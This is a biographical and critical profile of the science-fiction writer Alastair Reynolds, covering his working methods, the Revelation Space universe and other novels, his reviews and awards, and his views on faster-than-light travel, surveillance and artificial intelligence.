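On a good day Reynolds writes about 3,000 words, in blocks of a thousand spread from morning to late afternoon. It can take him a few months to settle into this routine. He dislikes writing first drafts, especially their openings. In 2008 he kept the internet out of his study. He prefers to write a book a year because he gets bored when one drags on, and his enthusiasm for a project seldom lasts more than six months.

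Before starting a story, Reynolds usually fills a file with rambling and sometimes contradictory notes until something coherent emerges, which can take anything from a morning to several weeks. In a blog post called "Gestation Time", Reynolds (2017) described a case where this went badly. He had told his readers that "Night Passage", a newly published story of about 16,000 words in the Revelation Space universe, took about five years. Then he checked his hard drive and found that he had opened the file of notes at the end of November 2009, almost eight years earlier.

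Over the next five or six years he started the story several times and abandoned each attempt. Every draft was less focused than the one before and moved further from the original idea. When he needed a new story for the anthology *Infinite Stars*, he threw out the drafts and went back to his notes from 2009. The finished story follows them closely, except for an added framing device. At his usual pace, 16,000 words is less than a week's work. He says that he has drifted away from an idea and returned to it "time and again", and that either he cannot learn from experience or the detour is necessary.

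The notes are not an outline, and Reynolds told Reaktor that he found the couple of novels he had outlined less satisfying than the ones he dived into "without much of a roadmap". In those, connections between parts of the story appeared late in the draft as if he had planned them, which he credits to his unconscious. Working this way presumably also led to some of those abandoned drafts.

*The Medusa Chronicles* needed more planning because it had two authors. Reynolds and Baxter exchanged ideas by email for months, then met in a hotel bar during the World Science Fiction Convention in London in August 2014 and divided the book into six novella-length parts, of which each wrote three. Baxter merged the parts into a single document, which they emailed back and forth for months. Each was free to rewrite or delete the other's work, and by the end neither could be sure who had written some passages.

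He has also planned some of his recent solo books in more detail. Before writing *Halcyon Years* (2025), he drew a cross-section of its setting, a starship about 50 kilometres long, and a map of the ship's interior. The map included an island that he later dropped, and he did not redraw the map when the story changed. In February and March 2026 he wrote chapter outlines for a novel about a police investigation in Wales in 2046. Reynolds (2026) said that he doesn't always work this way, but that a book of that kind made it "all but unavoidable".

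He had time for outlines partly because he was waiting for his editors. When he started publishing novels, they typically sent their first impressions of a manuscript within three to six weeks, and he could plan his year around that. He now expects to wait three to six months, which he puts down to overwork throughout publishing. He had delivered *Merlin's Way* by the end of October 2025, and the first edits arrived in late March. He didn't start writing the Welsh novel until he had dealt with them. Apple Books lists the publication date of *Merlin's Way* as 12 January 2027, more than fourteen months after he delivered it.

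## The major series, their reception and his public views

By the end of 2025 Gollancz had published twenty solo novels by Reynolds. Fourteen belong to series, with eight set in the Revelation Space universe and three each in the *Poseidon's Children* and *Revenger* trilogies. Most of them are space opera, which he described on BBC radio in June 2009 as "science fiction with all the stops pulled out". In that interview, transcribed in Vector's *Reynolds and Roberts on Today* (2009), he explained to the presenter that his new ten-book contract was not for one story in ten parts.

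### The Revelation Space universe

The Revelation Space books offer a fictional answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we have found no sign of intelligent life beyond Earth. The galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across and more than ten billion years old. Ships travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light could cross it in ten million years, about a thousandth of its age, so slow travel alone does not explain why no one has reached us. In the novels, the explanation is the Inhibitors, ancient machines that destroy civilisations once they reach a certain level of technology. They have left the galaxy full of ruins, and SF Encyclopedia notes that the plots often centre on someone unlocking an enormous artefact left by a dead species.

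Reynolds did not believe in anything like the Inhibitors. He told Locus in 2003 that he changed his mind every week about whether we are alone, but had gradually come to think we probably are.

*Revelation Space*, *Redemption Ark* and *Absolution Gap* tell the main story. *Chasm City* is a noir adventure outside that story, set on Yellowstone, a once highly civilised planet ruined by an alien nanotechnology plague. *Inhibitor Phase* (2021) returned to the main story after eighteen years.

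Reynolds filled this future with rival human factions because they gave him conflicts to write about. The Conjoiners, who link their minds through implants, began as an experiment. He said on The Cyberdelic Podcast, in about mid-2023, that fictional hive minds such as the Borg in *Star Trek* tend to absorb the individual, and that he wanted to write one with some attractions. He compared the Conjoiners to a metal, in which the atoms stay in place while electrons drift among them. The Conjoiners' thoughts spread through the group, but each member still has a personality. In an early story about them, a soldier goes to Mars to negotiate and ends up joining them.

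The genetically engineered pigs in Reynolds's fiction came about by accident. He told Knych in 2025 that he had booked a place at Milford, a writers' workshop, in about 1997 and needed something to take, so he brought a messy draft of "Galactic North". The story had to have a space pirate, and Reynolds made him a pig so that he would be less ordinary. When he later decided that his stories shared one history, it would have been odd to leave the pigs out of the rest. One of them, Scorpio, became a favourite with readers.

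The Prefect Dreyfus novels are police procedurals set before the plague, among the thousands of space habitats around Yellowstone. The first came out as *The Prefect* in 2007, and Gollancz reissued it as *Aurora Rising* ten years later. Reynolds told SFFWorld in 2008 that he wanted a plot like those of the television series *24*, in which a small crisis grows until it threatens a whole society. Readers of the earlier books already knew roughly what became of this society. He assumed they would accept that something survives and still want to know how much, and what was sacrificed for it. He pointed out that people enjoy *Casablanca* although they know who won the war.

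He also said in 2008 that a fictional universe eventually gets too crowded for new stories, and hoped that day was some way off. By 2025, he told Knych, it was getting harder to fit in another story without conflicting with things he had set up elsewhere. *Inhibitor Phase* had resolved some of the main story's loose threads and *Machine Vendetta* (2024) had finished the Dreyfus sequence, so it seemed a good point to step away. He wanted to write shorter, self-contained novels, perhaps set on Earth or closer to fantasy. He had no plans to return to the universe but did not rule it out.

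### Two trilogies

Reynolds set out to make *Poseidon's Children* optimistic. He told Locus in February 2011 that the first book would cover the next hundred years "with everything going as right as it could possibly go". He left out the villains and warring cyborg factions of his earlier books and took Arthur C. Clarke's novels as his model, in which the danger comes from space itself.

*Blue Remembered Earth* takes place in the 2160s, when Africa is the dominant technological power, and follows the Akinyas, a wealthy Tanzanian family. Reynolds told Lightspeed in 2012 that he had been listening to almost nothing but West African music when he thought of writing about such a future. He wanted to get away from the tired idea that the future belongs to the West.

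Visits to Kennedy Space Center in the late 2000s also made him hopeful, since people there were talking about returning to the Moon by 2019. He originally planned to set the three books 100, 1,000 and 10,000 years ahead and follow one family throughout. But a thousand years is some 35 generations, and he didn't think he had the skill to make a family saga out of that, so he compressed the trilogy into about 300 years. Reynolds made one of the Akinyas care more about elephants than about space, to show that people could settle the solar system without abandoning the Earth. Some readers were glad when "the elephant books" were over. Each volume had a different editor, and he found the trilogy a struggle.

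After swearing never to write another trilogy, Reynolds almost immediately started one with *Revenger* (2016). The books take place in a solar system broken up into a vast number of small worlds, with no computers and hardly any automation. Two sisters join the crew of a ship that raids ancient sealed worlds for treasure. SF Encyclopedia calls the first book "ostensibly Young Adult" and treats it as a homage to twentieth-century space opera, with antique technology central to the plot.

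### The standalone novels and *Merlin's Way*

In *House of Suns* (2008), set about six million years from now, a thousand clones of one woman travel the galaxy separately and meet at long intervals to exchange memories. Someone ambushes a reunion and kills most of them. For this book Reynolds brought back the force fields and tractor beams he had given up in 1984. In *Eversion* (2022), Silas Coade, a doctor who turns out to be an artificial intelligence, repeats much the same dangerous expedition, each time in a different kind of story, from a Jules Verne voyage to a 1930s space opera.

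*The Dagger in Vichy* (2025) is a novella about a troupe of actors in a future France after a collapse. Reynolds got stuck on a space opera in 2024, wrote the novella to make sure he was writing something, and then gave up on the space opera. *Halcyon Years* (2025) is a murder mystery in the manner of Raymond Chandler, with a detective called Yuri Gagarin. It is set on a generation starship, where people live their whole lives during the voyage.

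Gollancz still plans to publish *Merlin's Way* in January 2027, and on 21 November 2026 its online shop listed the date as 28 January. The American dates are less settled. Apple Books and Orbit's ebook listing give the same date, but Orbit's paperback page, copied in May 2026, gave 16 February. The novel combines four older stories about Merlin, who searches with his sentient ship for a weapon against the Huskers, a force that is wiping out humanity. Reynolds told Knych that he was adding about 30,000 words.

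### Awards and adaptations

*Chasm City* won the British Science Fiction Association (BSFA) Award for best novel. According to Science Fiction Awards Database's *British SF Association Awards 2002*, the ceremony took place in Jersey on 31 March 2002, and the losing books included Neil Gaiman's *American Gods*. In *Chasm City, by Alastair Reynolds*, a blogger at From the Heart of Europe would have voted for Jon Courtenay Grimwood's *Pashazade*, and suggests that being "hugely nice in person" cannot have hurt Reynolds with the voters.

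His first novel had already made the shortlists for the British SF Award (Locus, *2000 British SF Award Shortlist*, 2001) and the Arthur C. Clarke Award (Locus, *China Miéville wins Arthur C. Clarke Award*, 2001). The table lists his main award results, and any year given is the year of the award.

| Award | Won | Shortlisted |
|---|---|---|
| BSFA | *Chasm City* (2002) | *Revelation Space* (2001), *Century Rain* (2005) |
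| Locus | *Slow Bullets*, novella (2016); *Revenger*, young adult novel (2017) | |
| Sidewise (alternate history) | "The Fixation" | |
| Arthur C. Clarke | | *Revelation Space* (2001), *Pushing Ice* (2006), *House of Suns* (2009) |
| Hugo | | "Troika" (2011), *Slow Bullets* (2016) |
| Philip K. Dick | | *Bone Silence* (2021) |

SF Encyclopedia and Gollancz also credit Reynolds with a Seiun Award, a Japanese prize, but neither names the winning work. Knych's introduction wrongly credits him with a Hugo. When SFFWorld asked in 2008 whether he would rather have a Hugo or a New York Times bestseller, he said it depended on how badly he needed the money that day.

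In 2019 Netflix released animated versions of two of his short stories, "Zima Blue" and "Beyond the Aquila Rift", in the series *Love, Death & Robots*. The first is about a famous artist who gives up being human, and the second is about a starship crew stranded extremely far from home. The deal took about seven years, and Reynolds did not mention it publicly until a trailer came out. He had learned to be careful after a television series based on another story looked very likely and then gradually fell through over about a year.

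Reynolds and his agents turned down a film company that wanted a single Revelation Space story, because selling it separately would have made the rest less valuable. Discussions about filming the stories as a whole have gone on for more than a decade. He is pessimistic about the outcome but happy to collect the option money.

### Praise and complaints

SF Encyclopedia calls Reynolds, along with Iain M. Banks, "perhaps the most successful British Space Opera author of his generation". Jonathan Cowie's review of *Halcyon Years* in Amazing Stories found him "on top form". Logos con carne's *Reynolds* (2026) is favourable but ranks him below Neal Asher and Banks, because it found a couple of his books very disappointing and none of theirs.

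Critics disagreed about *House of Suns*. In his Vector review, Niall Harrison called it the most satisfying of the Reynolds novels he had read, and he quoted several other critics at length. Adam Roberts thought Reynolds "rather disgustingly skilled" at plotting, but was a quarter of the way through before he noticed that the chapters alternated between two narrators. Paul Kincaid couldn't tell their voices apart either, and added that because the two spend most of the book together, alternating between them shows the reader little that is new.

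Harrison partly defended the similarity between the narrators' voices. They are clones who regularly share their memories, and one even misremembers something that happened to the other as her own experience, so they ought to sound alike. This makes sense within the story but doesn't make the book easier to follow. He was less forgiving about the biology. A woman normally has no Y chromosome, so an exact clone of her could not be male, yet one of the narrators is. It annoyed him that a writer so scrupulous about the speed of light was careless about this.

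Reynolds sees his weaknesses a little differently. In March 2008, shortly before *House of Suns* came out, he told SFFWorld that he was good at atmosphere and at creating a "slightly broken-down and squalid future", but "less good at plotting". He also thought his dialogue and characters could be better. The reviews of *House of Suns* support his view of his characters much more than his view of his plotting. Pacing has been a problem in his other books, and Harrison preferred the chase at the end of *House of Suns* to the one at the end of *Century Rain*.

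Reynolds never set out to bring the Revelation Space books to a firm conclusion. He told Knych that people expect a series to have a book that "rounds everything off", but that he only ever had bits of a future history and wrote stories within it. He likes to leave much of the background unexplained. He is also critical of his first novel, now in a Masterworks edition, and said he could name twenty better books from 1999 or 2000.

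### Science, light speed and robots

Reynolds thinks his scientific training matters less to his fiction than people assume. He said on the radio in 2009 that many very good science-fiction writers have no such background, and he told Locus in 2011 that his own "may be more of a red herring". He keeps up with science by reading New Scientist and newspaper science pages. His first novel supports this view, since even the lift-shaft scene needs only school physics.

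In 2008 he told SFFWorld he was 95 per cent confident that faster-than-light travel is impossible, and that travel into the past is impossible for related reasons. Special relativity connects the two. Suppose a message takes a time $\Delta t$ to reach a star at a distance $\Delta x$. For someone moving at speed $v$ in the same direction, the time between its departure and its arrival is

$$\Delta t' = \frac{\Delta t - v\,\Delta x/c^2}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}}$$

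A message travelling at five times the speed of light would reach a star 10 light-years away in two years. But as measured by the crew of a ship passing the star at 80 per cent of the speed of light, heading away from the sender, the time between sending and arrival, $\Delta t'$, is $(2-8)/0.6 = -10$ years, so the message arrives ten years before it leaves. If the crew can reply at five times the speed of light, as they measure it, their answer gets home about five years before the original message was sent.

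Reynolds kept the other 5 per cent open because physicists do not yet fully understand quantum mechanics or general relativity. It irritates him when people class every story with faster-than-light travel as fantasy, as if questioning one part of physics were the same as believing in wizards.

Reynolds told *Lightspeed* in 2012 that he saw very strong arguments both for sending robots into space and for sending people. Astronomers tend to prefer robots, because space stations take money from probes and telescopes. As a science-fiction writer, he was thrilled to watch the International Space Station pass over his house with six people aboard. He expected robots and people to become more alike. Signals take minutes to reach Mars, so robots there have to make some decisions for themselves and will keep getting smarter, while people may need mechanical or mental augmentation to survive. A character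 in *Blue Remembered Earth* predicts that the difference between humans and robots will come to seem as minor as that between Protestants and Catholics. A friend, a Catholic scholar, took offence, and Reynolds called it "a flippant line of dialogue" that he wrote to show how someone centuries from now might see today's arguments.

By 2025 he was more cautious about sending people to Mars. He told Knych that a 200-year moratorium might be wise, because Mars may preserve evidence of early life, or even life itself, that visitors would contaminate. He did not accept that humanity needs a second planet as insurance, arguing that any technology that can carry people to Mars can also carry a nuclear weapon there.

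### Surveillance and artificial intelligence

*Blue Remembered Earth* also imagines an Earth where constant surveillance has eliminated crime. Reynolds told *Lightspeed* that he saw real benefits, since a child could never wander off and come to harm unnoticed, but worried about privacy and civil liberties. He thought it too soon to say whether surveillance in Britain would lead to a police state or simply a safer society. He left part of the novel's Moon free of surveillance so that the characters could argue about the issue.

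He is much more hostile to surveillance for advertising. He wrote "End User" for Nils Pihl, whose company works on augmented reality. In the story, a man accepts a free pair of smart glasses that show him advertisements for things he can afford. The things get cheaper as he loses his job, his girlfriend and his possessions. Once he has no money left, the glasses use him to track what other people are looking at. Pihl wanted a challenging story, and Reynolds said the brief called for a strongly negative one, so the story doesn't give his whole view. On the podcast he called targeted advertising "revolting and insidious", but he also looked forward to glasses that could translate a menu in Hong Kong, and described himself as broadly optimistic.

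Reynolds saw no benefit in deepfakes, which are convincing fake recordings of real people. Their existence also lets anyone dismiss a genuine recording as fake. The only solution he could imagine was a separate internet that verified every image from the camera onwards, and he didn't think anyone could build it now.

Other kinds of computing delighted him. As an amateur astronomer, he uses a website that can work out which part of the sky a photograph of stars shows, without any information about where the telescope was pointing. He wished he had had it as a professional.

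Artificial intelligence appears throughout his fiction, but he told Locus in 2003 that the AI revolution "just doesn't excite me as a writer". In 2025 he told Knych that large language models were technically impressive but were "very, very amped up" predictive text. He would not have called them AI during the previous twenty or thirty years, and he didn't know whether they would lead to human-level intelligence. Three AI conferences had invited him to speak that year. He said he had been frank about knowing no more than any reader of popular science, and that he had watched other science-fiction writers become gurus and stop writing.

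Reynolds was furious to find at least 20 of his titles in The Atlantic's searchable index of a library of pirated books that Meta had used to train its AI models. He acknowledged that the index could not prove that each book was there when Meta took the data. He still had to use WhatsApp, which Meta owns, because his running club and theatre group organised everything on it, and switching to another service would be useless unless everyone else did too.

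Reynolds accepted that AI could do good in medicine by finding patterns in large databases that no human would notice. He did not want it in the arts, even if he could not tell its work from a human's. He had once thought creative work was safe from automation, but now he worried that machines would flood the market for cheap ebooks, where some readers will accept anything that meets a minimum standard, and leave too little money for human writers.

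In January 2026 he published a cheerful story about life in 2050, commissioned by the insurer Zurich. In Zurich's *Meet the world of tomorrow* he says that robot companionship may become very important to an ageing population. The campaign was meant to create hope, so its tone, like that of "End User", is not a reliable guide to his views. That May, on his blog Approaching Pavonis Mons by Balloon, he listed "seeing your work scraped for AI training models" among writers' legitimate complaints, along with the decline of the mass-market paperback.
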